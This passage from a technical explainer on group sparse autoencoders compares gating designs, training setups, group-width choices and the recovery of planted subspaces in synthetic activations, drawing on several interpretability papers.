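|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2.000, 0) | (2.000, 0) |
| Tuesday | (1.247, 1.564) | (1.247, 1.564) |
| Wednesday | (−0.445, 1.950) | (0, 1.950) |
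| Thursday | (−1.802, 0.868) | (0, 0.868) |
| Friday | (−1.802, −0.868) | (0, 0) |
| Saturday | (−0.445, −1.950) | (0, 0) |
| Sunday | (1.247, −1.564) | (1.247, 0) |

When the coefficients on perpendicular directions must be nonnegative, only Monday and Tuesday are preserved. Sunday becomes a weaker Monday, Thursday becomes a weaker Wednesday, and Friday and Saturday become zero. More is lost in wider groups, because nonnegative coefficients cover only $1/2^r$ of an $r$-dimensional subspace, or 1/64 for a group of width six.

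Engels and his colleagues tested group SAEs on artificial circles. Each group had two directions with nonnegative coefficients, so no single group with perpendicular directions could cover a whole circle. This probably partly explains why they kept finding several groups per plane.

Signed coefficients also have a drawback. A latent that can go negative may represent one concept with positive values and an unrelated one with negative values, and a signed group could mix concepts in the same way. Fel and colleagues argue for signed coefficients because they model activations as sums of points from low-dimensional regions, and nothing in that model confines the points to a cone.

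### Why counting groups is the most probable estimate

Fel and colleagues derive the objective at the start of this section from that model. They assume that the dictionary is known and that an activation is a sum of group contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry. Each group is present with probability $\eta$, in which case its coefficients are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ in its $r$-dimensional subspace. Otherwise they are zero. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability at zero and the slab is the uniform distribution over the ball.

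The most probable code, given $x$, maximises the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the noise, or equivalently minimises the sum of their negative logarithms. The noise gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Each absent group adds $-\log(1-\eta)$. Each active group adds $-\log(\eta/V)$, where $V$ is the volume of the ball, because a flat density over the ball equals $1/V$ everywhere in it. If $n$ of the $K$ groups are active, the prior's part is a constant plus $n\log\frac{(1-\eta)V}{\eta}$. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ gives

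$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda n, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\frac{(1-\eta)V}{\eta}$$

An active group adds the same penalty $\lambda$ wherever its point lies in the ball, so the penalty gives no reason to shrink the point. $\lambda$ is larger for rarer features and noisier data. It also increases with width, because $V$ grows as $R^r$. With $\eta=0.01$, $R=3$ and $\sigma=0.2$, $\lambda$ is about 0.32 for a group of width two. If the groups don't overlap, activating one lowers the reconstruction term by half the group's squared norm, so it lowers the total loss when the norm exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}\approx0.80$. At width three, the threshold rises to 0.86. Without overlap, the ideal gate is therefore the hard threshold, which either keeps a group unchanged or drops it.

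A different assumption about the slab leads to a different gate. If the slab's density falls off exponentially with the norm, the most probable estimate is the one that minimizes a loss with the group lasso penalty. Shrinkage thus amounts to assuming that weak values of a feature are more common than strong ones.

The form of this result is more reliable than the value of $\lambda$. The calculation compares a probability at zero with a probability density everywhere else, so $\lambda$ depends on the units of the coefficients. The prior also describes real features only roughly. It assumes that features activate independently, but features in text often occur together, and weekdays lie near a ring, rarely near the middle of a ball. Fel and colleagues developed the argument for vision models. They suspect that the prior would not fit language if block sparsity were applied to it directly, citing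 work on how language activations are structured over time.

### A gate separate from the coefficients

With a norm gate, the same numbers determine whether a group is active and where the point lies within it. This can hide a feature whose value is near zero. If a group represents temperature, with cold on one side of zero and hot on the other, a lukewarm value has a small norm and the gate drops it. The reconstruction loses little, but a person reading the active groups would conclude that the text didn't mention temperature.

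Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the two jobs for ordinary latents. Their Gated SAE computes two linear scores per latent:

$$a_j(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,w_j\cdot x + b_j > 0\,\big]\;\cdot\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w'_j\cdot x + b'_j\big)$$

The first factor is 1 if the latent is on and 0 if it is off, and the second estimates its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate score, so it can push latents off without shrinking the strengths of those that stay on. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so they add a loss term that trains the gate scores to reconstruct $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder. This raises the computation per training step by half. To save parameters, they make $w'_j$ a rescaled copy of $w_j$, which reduces the whole function to a JumpReLU. In their tests on language models, the shrinkage disappeared.

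Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann tried gated and TopK versions of their group SAE. The sum-of-norms version had explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity, but the gated and TopK versions showed no such gain, and TopK worked especially badly. The researchers didn't investigate why. SASA and the designs of Fel and colleagues also choose groups by rank, so something else in the setup may have caused TopK's poor results.

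A norm gate can open everywhere on a circle centred on the origin and stay closed at the centre, but a linear gate can't. A linear gate opens a group when a single score $w_g\cdot x+b_g$ is positive. The score's average around the circle is $b_g$, which is also its value at the centre, so a score that is positive all the way round must be positive at the centre too. To detect weekdays arranged in such a circle, a linear gate needs another direction on which all seven days score highly. The intensity that Engels and colleagues found in their weekday clusters might serve, as it varies along an axis outside the plane of the circle.

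### A parent latent that opens a small dictionary

The hierarchical SAE of Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, assumes that such a direction exists. It builds on earlier work that found two representations for categories in language models. A concept like "dog" has one direction for being a dog at all, and a low-dimensional subspace in which each breed is a corner of a polytope. The design has a layer of ordinary latents, the parents, and attaches a small SAE to each one. A forward pass runs as follows:

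1. The top layer computes one number per parent and keeps the $k$ largest.
2. Each active parent $j$ adds its direction $d_j$, scaled by its number $z_j$.
3. A matrix $P_j$ projects the activation into the parent's low-dimensional subspace, and the inner SAE, $\mathrm{SAE}^j$, encodes the result with 16 or 64 sublatents.
4. The inner SAE keeps only its strongest sublatent, and a matrix $U_j$ maps the decoded vector back to the full space.

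$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k}\Big(z_j\,d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}^j(P_j x)\Big)$$

The parent's activation, a single number, gates its whole inner dictionary, so "corgi" can be active only if "dog" is. The inner code is sparse because only the strongest sublatent of each active parent is kept, with one strength. (The paper's pseudocode omits this step, but its formula and text include it.) The subspace therefore limits where the sublatents can lie and doesn't serve as a set of free coordinates.

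This suits categories such as dog breeds or the seven weekdays, where one sublatent per value is enough. For a feature that varies continuously around a circle, the parent again needs many sublatents to cover the circle. If they are evenly spaced and only one is active at a time, the worst error is about 20% of the radius with 16 sublatents and about 5% with 64.

Most of the loss is reconstruction error. Muchane and colleagues add a term, weighted at 0.1, for how well the parents alone reconstruct the activation, so that the parents are meaningful and don't merely route activations to the inner SAEs. Two smaller penalties discourage redundant parents and nonzero values among the latents the gate didn't select. The inner SAEs add little computation to a forward pass because they run only for active parents, but if a parent fails to fire, none of its children can fire either.

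### A sum of groups or a choice of one

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to find manifolds in language models, also selects multidimensional units by their norm but computes the coefficients differently. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the model applies an affine map and a LeakyReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, then splits the resulting vector into pieces, one per "expert". Each expert compresses its piece into a few numbers, and a batch-level gate keeps the experts whose compressed vectors have the largest norms. To decode, each selected expert expands its numbers, and a shared matrix maps the results into the activation space.

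SMixAE still sums its experts' contributions, so several experts can describe one activation. Fel and colleagues blame the rectifier for SMixAE's weaker recovery of planted subspaces. Recovery improved when they removed it and replaced the batch-level gate with a per-token ranking, but they made both changes together, so we can't tell which one helped. The argument about cones is also weaker here than for a plain group, because nonnegative entries can reach the whole subspace if an expert's piece has more entries than its compressed vector.

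The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues applied to language models in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) makes a different assumption about how an activation arises. It draws one component $c$ from a list, then a point in that component's subspace, and adds noise:

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the component's centre, $W_c$ spans its subspace and $z$ is a Gaussian vector of coordinates. Apart from the centre and a noise level for each component, this is the group model with exactly one active group. Instead of using a gate, the model calculates the probability that each component produced $x$. These probabilities add up to 1, and the reconstruction is the average of the components' reconstructions, weighted by their probabilities.

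Suppose two features lie in a plane, one along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical, with no centres. A token has both at strength 2, so $x=(2,2)$. Two groups of width one contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to $x$ exactly. The mixture's two components would also give (2, 0) and (0, 2), but a weighted average of them always lies on the line between the two points, and the closest it gets is (1, 1), which is half of $x$. The equal weights would mean uncertainty about which feature is present, when in fact both are.

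The mixture could handle this token with a third component for the combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 48 features occur four at a time, there are 194,580 possible combinations. Fel and colleagues found that the mixture's subspaces were still usable when they ignored its probabilities and added the best-fitting subspaces together. That improved the recovery of planted features considerably, though it abandons the mixture's assumption that each activation comes from one component. A mixture is better suited to assigning each activation to a region, such as a topic, than to separating features that occur together.

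### The gates compared

| Gate | What opens a unit | Effect on the coefficients | Sparsity control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group soft threshold (Group Lasso design of Fel and colleagues) | norm above a learned $\theta_g$ | shortens them by $\theta_g$ | sum of group norms | shrinkage; number of active groups not fixed |
| Top $s$ norms (Dalili and Mahdavi; Fel and colleagues; Chang and Krutsylo) | norm among the $s$ largest on the token | none | $s$ | same number of groups on every token |
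| Batch-level top norms (SMixAE) | norm among the $sB$ largest in the batch | none | average of $s$ per token | selection depends on the other tokens |
| Hard threshold per group | norm above a learned $\theta_g$ | none | a penalty on active groups | threshold needs an approximate gradient |
| Separate linear gate (Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for single latents) | linear score above zero | none | L1 penalty on the gate scores only | can't detect a circle centred on the origin |
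| Parent latent (Muchane and colleagues) | parent among the $k$ largest | keeps one sublatent | $k$ parents, one sublatent each | splits continuous features |
| Mixture probabilities (Shafran and colleagues) | no hard gate; weights add up to 1 | averages across components | one component per activation, by assumption | can't add features that occur together |

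## How are the groups trained, and how wide should they be?

Training runs ordinary text through a frozen language model, collects the activations at one layer, and adjusts the encoder and decoder until a few groups can rebuild them. Dalili and Mahdavi repeat the following step, given here with their settings for GPT-2 Small:

1. Rescale every decoder direction to unit length.
2. Collect the activations of 4,096 tokens from layer 7 and normalise each one.
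3. Compute every group's coefficients, keep the 20 groups with the largest norms on each token, and decode.
4. Take the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the tokens.
5. Find the coefficients that have stayed at zero for the last 100 steps. Use the ones with the largest values before the gate to reconstruct the error left by step 3, and add the squared error of that attempt to the loss.
6. Add a penalty on the number of dimensions each group uses.
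7. Move both matrices one step down the gradient with Adam, a standard optimiser.

A run on 300 million tokens takes about 73,000 of these steps. The learning rate rises to $4\times10^{-4}$ over the first 1,000 steps and falls over the last fifth of training.

| Run | Model and layer | Groups | Width | Active groups | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Negative Results on Group SAEs* | GPT-2, layer 7 | not given | 2 | set by the penalty | not given | not given |
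| Dalili and Mahdavi, main GPT-2 run | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 4,096 | 6 | 20 | OpenWebText | 300M |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, smaller GPT-2 run | GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 2,048 | 6 | 10 | OpenWebText | 150M |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, Mistral run | Mistral 7B, layer 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 10 on average | the Pile | 500M |

OpenWebText is a collection of web pages, and the Pile is a larger mix of text sources. The Mistral run uses a batch-level gate during training and a fixed cut-off on the norm afterwards. The smaller GPT-2 run and the Mistral run each use half as many directions and tokens as the published SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi compare it with.

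For the main GPT-2 run, they trained their own ordinary SAEs for comparison, on the same text and with the same number of directions and active scalars. Unlike the grouped SAEs, the ordinary ones had no warm-up period and received unnormalised activations, which could explain part of any gap between the designs.

### Copies of one direction within a group

In the width-two groups of Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann, copying one direction cut the penalty by 29%, and the reduction grows with width. If $r$ copies each have a coefficient of $c/r$, the group's contribution still has length $c$, but the norm of its coefficients is $c/\sqrt r$. At width six, copying would cut the penalty by 59%.

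Their fix, a loss term that penalizes positive dot products, still allows two opposite directions, which also span only a line. The groups in their tests did not end up that way.

A gate that ranks groups by norm removes the cause, because the loss no longer contains the norm and a copied direction only wastes a dimension. Partial overlap can still distort the ranking. Suppose a group's two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Coefficients of (1, 1) produce a contribution of length 1.90, and coefficients of (1, −1) produce one of length 0.63. The coefficient norm is 1.41 in both cases, so the gate ranks them equally.

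This can happen in SASA, which fixes only the length of each direction. The Grassmannian design of Fel and colleagues prevents it by requiring the directions in a group to be perpendicular. Gradient steps don't preserve that property, so Fel and colleagues restore it every 20 steps with a QR decomposition. In a group of width two, this rescales the first direction to unit length, subtracts the part of the second that points along the first, and rescales what is left, without changing the plane they span. Fel and colleagues found that correcting every 20 steps is enough because the directions drift slowly.

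### Groups that never open

The auxiliary loss in step 5 is for groups that never reach the top $s$ and so get no gradient from the reconstruction error. It treats the error left by the active groups as a fixed target, so it can't change the active groups to make that error easier for the idle groups to fit.

SASA selects idle coefficients individually for its auxiliary loss, up to 384 per token on GPT-2 and 256 on Mistral. On Mistral, a coefficient counts as idle after 1,000 steps without activity, or about 4 million tokens. SASA ranks the coefficients by signed value, so strongly negative ones are not selected, and a dead group may be trained in only some of its directions. The auxiliary loss of Fel and colleagues works on whole groups, with a weight of $1/s$.

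In the Vanilla design, Fel and colleagues initialize the encoder to the transposed decoder and scale it so that the group norms start at the right size. They report that this prevents most dead groups without any auxiliary loss.

### A penalty on the number of dimensions

A fixed width is a guess about features whose dimensions nobody knows. Dalili and Mahdavi make the groups wide and add a penalty that lets each one use fewer dimensions than it has. When group $g$ is open, the matrix $W_g = D_gE_g$ turns the activation into the group's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it passes on each of a set of perpendicular directions. A group of width six that copies one plane exactly and ignores everything else has singular values of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The penalty is

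$$\lambda_{\text{dim}}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\|W_g\|_*$$

where $\|W_g\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. The sum stands in for the number of nonzero values, which has no useful gradient, just as the L1 penalty stands in for the number of active latents. Rotating a group's basis leaves $W_g$ unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favour any particular basis.

The test used artificial activations, each the sum of eight features from a pool of 128. Each feature had between one and eight dimensions. The autoencoder had 128 groups of width 10. A group's effective rank was the smallest number of singular values whose squares made up 90% of the sum of all the squares.

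| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, groups matched to one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Effective rank, groups matched to eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Variance explained | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The penalty shrinks the groups for narrow features much more than those for wide ones, as intended. But a group for a one-dimensional feature still uses about four dimensions, so its rank is a poor estimate of the feature's dimension. The spare dimensions probably reconstruct parts of other features. The coefficient $\lambda_{\text{dim}}$ was 300 in this test and 0.5 in the GPT-2 runs, where the activations have a different scale, so the test doesn't show how strongly the penalty acts on a language model.

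### When a single group is optimal

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove a theorem about training with this penalty on a single feature. Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly over the sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of dimension $q$, with no noise and no other features. If the groups have width at least $q$, one group opens at a time, and $\lambda_{\text{dim}}$ lies between 0 and $t^2/q$, then every global minimum of the average loss sends almost all of the values to one group, whose map $W_g$ spans exactly the feature's subspace.

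A circle of radius 2 with $\lambda_{\text{dim}}=0.4$ shows why. The best single group multiplies every point by 0.9, which gives a squared error of 0.04, a penalty of $0.4\times(0.9+0.9)=0.72$, and a loss of 0.76. If one group instead takes the points within 45° of the horizontal axis and another takes the rest, each half still varies along both axes, so both groups need two dimensions. Even with the best map for each half, the loss rises to 1.33, because the penalty depends on the map and not on how many tokens pass through it. With $\lambda_{\text{dim}}=0$, both arrangements reach zero error and have the same loss.

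Because of the factor of 0.9, the penalty brings back some shrinkage. The loss as written also disadvantages rare features, because a group adds the same penalty no matter how rarely it opens, while its benefit to reconstruction is averaged over all tokens.

Real activations don't meet the theorem's conditions. They contain many features at once, and the encoder has to find the right groups among thousands, a problem Dalili and Mahdavi leave to future work. Activations for weekdays lie near seven points and don't fill a circle. The theorem also describes the best solution but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

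### Two groups for one feature

Experiments on a design without the penalty suggest that training often leaves some features divided between groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the Grassmannian design on artificial activations built from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. They used 256 groups of width three, enough for two groups per feature, but some features were still divided, almost always between exactly two groups.

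They followed 83 such pairs of groups through training. Both groups began to fire with the feature around the third pass over the data. Their subspaces first grew more alike, until the overlap was about twice that of random subspaces. They then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular, with each group representing part of the feature's shape.

Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that when two groups represent the same feature, both first learn its strongest axes of variation. Each then gets gradients only from the tokens on which it fires, which reinforces the differences between them. Eventually each covers variation that the other misses, so gradient descent doesn't remove either. They say they don't fully understand this, since such a pair reconstructs best when both groups fire, and the gate makes it hard for both to fire. Removing the auxiliary loss made no significant difference,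 nor did removing the schedule that changes the number of active groups during training.

Their repair, Tournament Top-K, changes how the gate selects groups:

1. After about 16 passes over the data, go through the groups on each token in order of decreasing norm.
2. Skip a group if its subspace overlaps with that of an already accepted group by more than 0.1, and record a win for the accepted one.
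3. If the overlap of a pair ever exceeds 0.5, permanently favour the group with more wins whenever the two compete.

Two groups that share a feature can no longer fire together, so each has to reconstruct the whole feature on the tokens where it is selected. This makes them more alike and pushes their overlap past 0.5, after which one takes over. Groups that overlap only early in training, before they settle on different features, rarely fire on the same tokens later, so the rule hardly affects them. On artificial data in which some features tend to occur together, the change raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the two thresholds by watching how overlaps developed in this data, so other data may need different ones.

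### How wide to make the groups

We can't choose the group width by reconstruction quality. With the number of active groups fixed, Fel and colleagues found that wider groups always reconstructed better because they have more coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi instead fixed the number of active scalars and measured family absorption, which is roughly how much of a concept family, such as weekdays, is represented outside the units chosen for it. With 24,576 directions and 120 active scalars, mean family absorption fell from 43.4% at width two to 23.9% at width six.

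They ran a fuller set of widths with 12,288 directions. The table gives mean family absorption, with the number of active groups in brackets.

| Width | 30 active scalars | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3% (15) | 29.2% (30) | 51.4% (60) | 78.9% (120) |
| 4 | – | 28.1% (15) | 36.0% (30) | 57.4% (60) |
| 6 | 7.9% (5) | 5.5% (10) | 25.5% (20) | 36.6% (40) |
| 8 | – | – | 5.1% (15) | 50.5% (30) |

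Width six beats width two in every column, but it also has fewer groups active on each token. With 30 active groups, absorption worsens with width, from 29.2% at width two to 36.0% at width four and 50.5% at width eight. With 60 active groups, width two again does slightly better than width four, but with 15, width eight does best by far. Much of the benefit of wide groups may therefore come from having fewer of them active, which leaves fewer other groups to take over part of a family. The number of groups in the dictionary also changes with width, so these runs can't separate the causes. The scores are noisy too, with a standard deviation of about 8 points for width six at 240 active scalars.

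Width matters less for a feature that one direction can represent. Dalili and Mahdavi ran a similar test on the first letter of a word. With 30 active scalars and 12,288 directions, mean absorption was 7.7% at width two and 14.9% at width six. With 120 active scalars and 24,576 directions, it was 13.9% at width two and 11.3% at width six, so neither width was consistently better.

Fel and colleagues choose the width that minimizes description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. These bits cover the list of active groups, their coefficients, the remaining error and a small share of the dictionary. Groups save the most bits on the list, since naming 20 active groups out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while naming 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,089. Wider groups also leave less error but need more coefficients, so some width minimizes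 the total.

For DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the minimum lay between two and four dimensions in the Grassmannian design and one and three in the Vanilla design. It shifted to smaller widths as the dictionary grew, since a larger dictionary can cover one feature with several small groups. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and trust the general pattern more than any particular width.

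They also measured how many dimensions the DINOv3 groups use, using stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when the groups were 16 wide. They conclude that a typical DINOv3 feature is about three-dimensional.

Effective rank, here the exponential of the entropy of the variances, gives a much larger number for the same groups, around 10 at width 16 in the Grassmannian and Vanilla designs. Stable rank and effective rank differ when one direction is strong and many are weak. If one direction has a variance of 1 and fifteen others have 0.3, the stable rank is 2.4 and the effective rank is 14.7. In the Group Lasso design, effective rank was under 3 at width 16, because its penalty concentrates each group on a few directions. The figure of two to four dimensions therefore describes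 where most of the variation lies, and the groups use the other dimensions a little. That figure also comes from images and may not carry over to text.

### Mixing widths in one dictionary

Features differ in dimension, which seems to be a reason to use groups of several widths in one dictionary. Jerpelea and Ananthram also saw a single three-dimensional group take on up to three one-dimensional features, which defeats the purpose of separating them. They built a dictionary of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional groups, but all four methods they tried for selecting among the groups failed.

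- Ranking by norm favoured the wide groups. Most straight-line features ended up in three-dimensional groups, and the recovery of curved features collapsed.
- Dividing each norm by $\sqrt r$ before ranking favoured the one-dimensional groups instead.
- Subtracting a cost proportional to the width from each norm failed in a similar way, although they could tune the cost.
- Replacing the ranking with a learned threshold for each group and a penalty on active groups did not work either.

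The first two failures follow from the geometry. A wide group whose subspace contains a narrow group's direction always has at least as large a norm, so the narrow group can't outrank it, even for a one-dimensional feature. Dividing the norm by $\sqrt r$ overcorrects. For a feature value of length 2 in three dimensions, the correct group scores $2/\sqrt3\approx1.15$. The value's largest coordinate is at least that large in absolute value, so if each axis has its own one-dimensional group, one of them always matches or outranks the correct group.

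Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a dictionary with groups of different widths would reach a lower loss than one with groups of equal width, if each feature were in a group of the right width. Training did not reach that lower loss, because a feature settles in a group during the first passes over the data, and moving it to another raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Which directions belong together

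Choosing which directions to group together has the same difficulty. All the runs in the table above fix the groups in advance and rely on training to fill them with directions that belong together. Engels lists three objections to this. First, many features may need a group of one direction, and others a group of more than two. Second, one direction may belong to several groups, as a weekday direction might if weekdays vary along more than the circle's two axes. Third, the penalty on group norms doesn't push training towards a better grouping.

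That last objection explains why the SAE could not regroup its vectors after Engels shuffled them among the groups. Suppose latents $u$ and $v$ fire together but are in different groups, and $u$ shares its group with an unrelated direction $w$. Gradient descent can bring $v$ into $u$'s group only by rotating $w$ towards $v$. Halfway there, the rotated vector is at 45° to both original directions and can reconstruct only half of $w$'s squared length. Unless another latent already covers $w$, the loss rises on every token whose activation contains $w$, well before the new grouping reduces the loss.

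Engels and his colleagues considered several ways around this. The simplest was to periodically regroup latents by how often they fire together, but they never tried it. Brinkmann proposed treating any run of consecutively numbered active latents as a group, so that group sizes could vary. Engels believes Brinkmann tried this without promising results.

Engels worked on a "group space", in which every latent has a position in one or two dimensions and nearby latents form a group. He tested the idea on a table of positions, without an autoencoder. The loss pulled items that occurred together to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed the others at least 1 apart. When the data contained one pair at a time, the pairs formed correctly. When each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, the pairs still formed, but the points as a whole made a ring, because the loss also pulled together pairs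 that happened to co-occur. This problem would probably be worse in language, where many unrelated features are active on the same token. Pushing latents apart also takes a lot of computation, since each active latent has to be compared with the whole dictionary.

### How much text training needs

Most of the training time goes to running the language model. On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations for a million tokens takes about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them. They timed a full pass through the model, but the activations come from layer 8 of 32. Stopping there would cut the model's time to about a quarter and the ratio to roughly 6. Either way, a design that needs fewer tokens saves more time than one with a faster autoencoder.

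They argue that splitting a feature increases the number of tokens needed, because every piece needs its own examples. Suppose $N$ directions cover a feature, one is active at a time, and each should receive at least one token with probability $1-\delta$. The number of tokens $n$ containing the feature must then satisfy

$$n \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\ln\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take the longest to find. For a group, they prove that the subspace can be estimated to within an error $\varepsilon$, with the same probability, if

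$$n \;\ge\; 128\,q^2\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2d}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a circle in Mistral 7B, with an error of 10% of the radius and 95% confidence, the second formula gives about 615,000 tokens. Sixteen lines reach the same accuracy, and the first formula gives 86 tokens for them. Taken at face value, the formulas imply that splitting the circle into lines takes about 7,000 times fewer tokens.

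The first formula gives a minimum, and it covers only the chance to see one example per direction in an existing dictionary. The second gives a guarantee, but a very loose one, because its proof assumes that the feature appears without noise, and in that case any two tokens at different angles determine the circle's plane exactly.

Only the growth rates support the argument, and only for higher-dimensional features. As the allowed error shrinks, the number of tokens in the guarantee for a group grows as $(t/\varepsilon)^2$. With one active direction, $N$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{q-1}$, and the token count for splitting grows slightly faster than $N$. For a circle, the token count therefore grows more slowly for splitting than for a group. In three dimensions the two growth rates are nearly equal, and in four or more, splitting needs more tokens once the error is small enough.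 Dalili and Mahdavi call this a potential drawback. In their 300-million-token GPT-2 run, a circular feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 would appear about 3,000 times, enough to give each of sixteen lines many examples.

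## Do they recover subspaces that were planted in synthetic data?

No one knows the full set of features in GPT-2, so researchers can't check whether a group of latents trained on its activations represents one feature, part of one, or several. They test on synthetic activations instead. They choose the subspaces, make each vector by adding points from a few of them, train an autoencoder on the vectors alone, and compare its groups with the original subspaces.

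Most synthetic data for SAEs can't test whether they recover planted subspaces because it contains only single directions. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, every feature is one unit vector with a firing probability, which the paper describes as the standard setting in SAE research. Even single directions are hard to recover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic setup.

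### Scoring a recovered subspace

Fel and colleagues match each planted feature to the group whose firing best predicts the feature's presence. They then take the vectors in which the feature is present and compare the group's contribution $\hat m$ with the feature's true contribution $m$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum\|m-\hat m\|^2}{\sum\|m-\bar m\|^2}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the feature's average contribution. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a group that always returned the average would score 0.

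For a circle of radius 2 centered on the origin, a group that reconstructs it at radius 1.8 scores 0.99, so a little shrinkage barely lowers the score. A group that spans the plane but is inactive on one vector in five scores 0.8. A group that spans only one of the plane's two axes scores 0.5.

### Sixteen hundred circles

The synthetic data in *Negative Results on Group SAEs* has 1,600 planes in 200 dimensions. Two random unit vectors $a$ and $b$ span each plane, which contains the curve $a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta$. This curve is close to a circle because random directions in 200 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each circle appears in a data point with probability 1/100, so there are about 16 circles per point.

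The researchers first trained two ordinary SAEs, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, or 8 and 16 per circle. They assigned a latent to a plane if its decoder direction kept more than 99% of its length when projected onto the plane, which means it was within about 8° of the plane. Both SAEs found the planes, but the larger one had about twice as many latents in each. Four directions per plane would have been enough with nonnegative coefficients. But the data contained nothing else for the extra latents to represent, so the test doesn't show that an SAE would split a circle when it could learn a new feature instead.

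The SAEs also recovered only about half of the variance. Interference between planes may be part of the reason. If an encoder simply projects a data point onto each plane, the 16 circles that are present also produce a usually small projection onto every other plane. With unit circles, about three of the 1,584 absent circles would by chance get a projection longer than 1, the length expected for a circle that is present.

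The researchers then trained group SAEs of width two. After they stopped the groups from learning duplicate directions, each group held two perpendicular directions in one true plane. But several groups still shared each plane, as ordinary latents had. They report no recovery score for the groups. The coefficients were nonnegative, so the result may not apply to groups with signed coefficients.

### Sums of lines and curved shapes

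Fel and colleagues planted fewer features, 128 in a 128-dimensional space. Half are line segments, and the other half are curved shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and helices, each in a random subspace of two or three dimensions. The subspaces add up to about 240 dimensions, so they overlap much less than 1,600 planes in 200 dimensions. Each vector is the sum of four features picked at random, without noise. All the shapes have the same average size so that those with large coordinates, such as the Swiss roll, don't dominate the loss. Training used 300,000 vectors and scoring used another 100,000.

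| Design | Recovery (mean $R^2$) | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three group designs of Fel and colleagues | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Least squares with the true subspaces given | 0.99 | – |

The SAE's score depends on how many latents it spreads a feature across. Fel and colleagues allow the SAE's coefficients to be negative and count only as many of its latents as the feature has dimensions, so two for a circle. Suppose eight signed latents each cover a different eighth of a circle's points. Together they explain about 99% of the circle's variance, but the best two cover only a quarter of the points and score about 0.25. An SAE with a low score may therefore still reconstruct the activations well.

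The mixture from *From Directions to Regions* assumes one component per activation, but every synthetic vector here is a sum of four features. The mixture's reconstruction of whole vectors levelled off at an $R^2$ of about 0.47. When Fel and colleagues instead summed its best-fitting subspaces, recovery rose to 0.88, so the mixture had found most of the right subspaces.

SMixAE stayed below the plain group designs even after its repair.

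The test favours those designs in two ways. Fel and colleagues generated the data from exactly the model they used to derive the designs. They also report each method at its best configuration from a sweep. For the Vanilla design, this was 256 groups of width four, with four groups active. That matches the number of features in each vector, which nobody knows for a language model.

The score also misses most cases in which one group holds several features. Suppose a group of width three holds three perpendicular line segments. When only one of them is present, the group reconstructs it exactly. The group adds something that doesn't belong only when one of the other two is also present, which happens about 5% of the time. Each segment therefore scores about 0.95, the same as a feature with a group to itself.

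### Features of up to sixteen dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA on the same artificial vectors as their TopK SAE, which had spread 16-dimensional features over 646.8 latents. Each vector is a sum of four of 256 features. SASA activated four groups per vector and had no penalty on dimensions, so each vector had 64 active scalars with groups of width 16 and 32 with groups of width 8.

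| Feature dimension | Groups used, width 16 | Groups used, width 8 | Variance explained, width 16 | Variance explained, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 95.6% | 83.0% |

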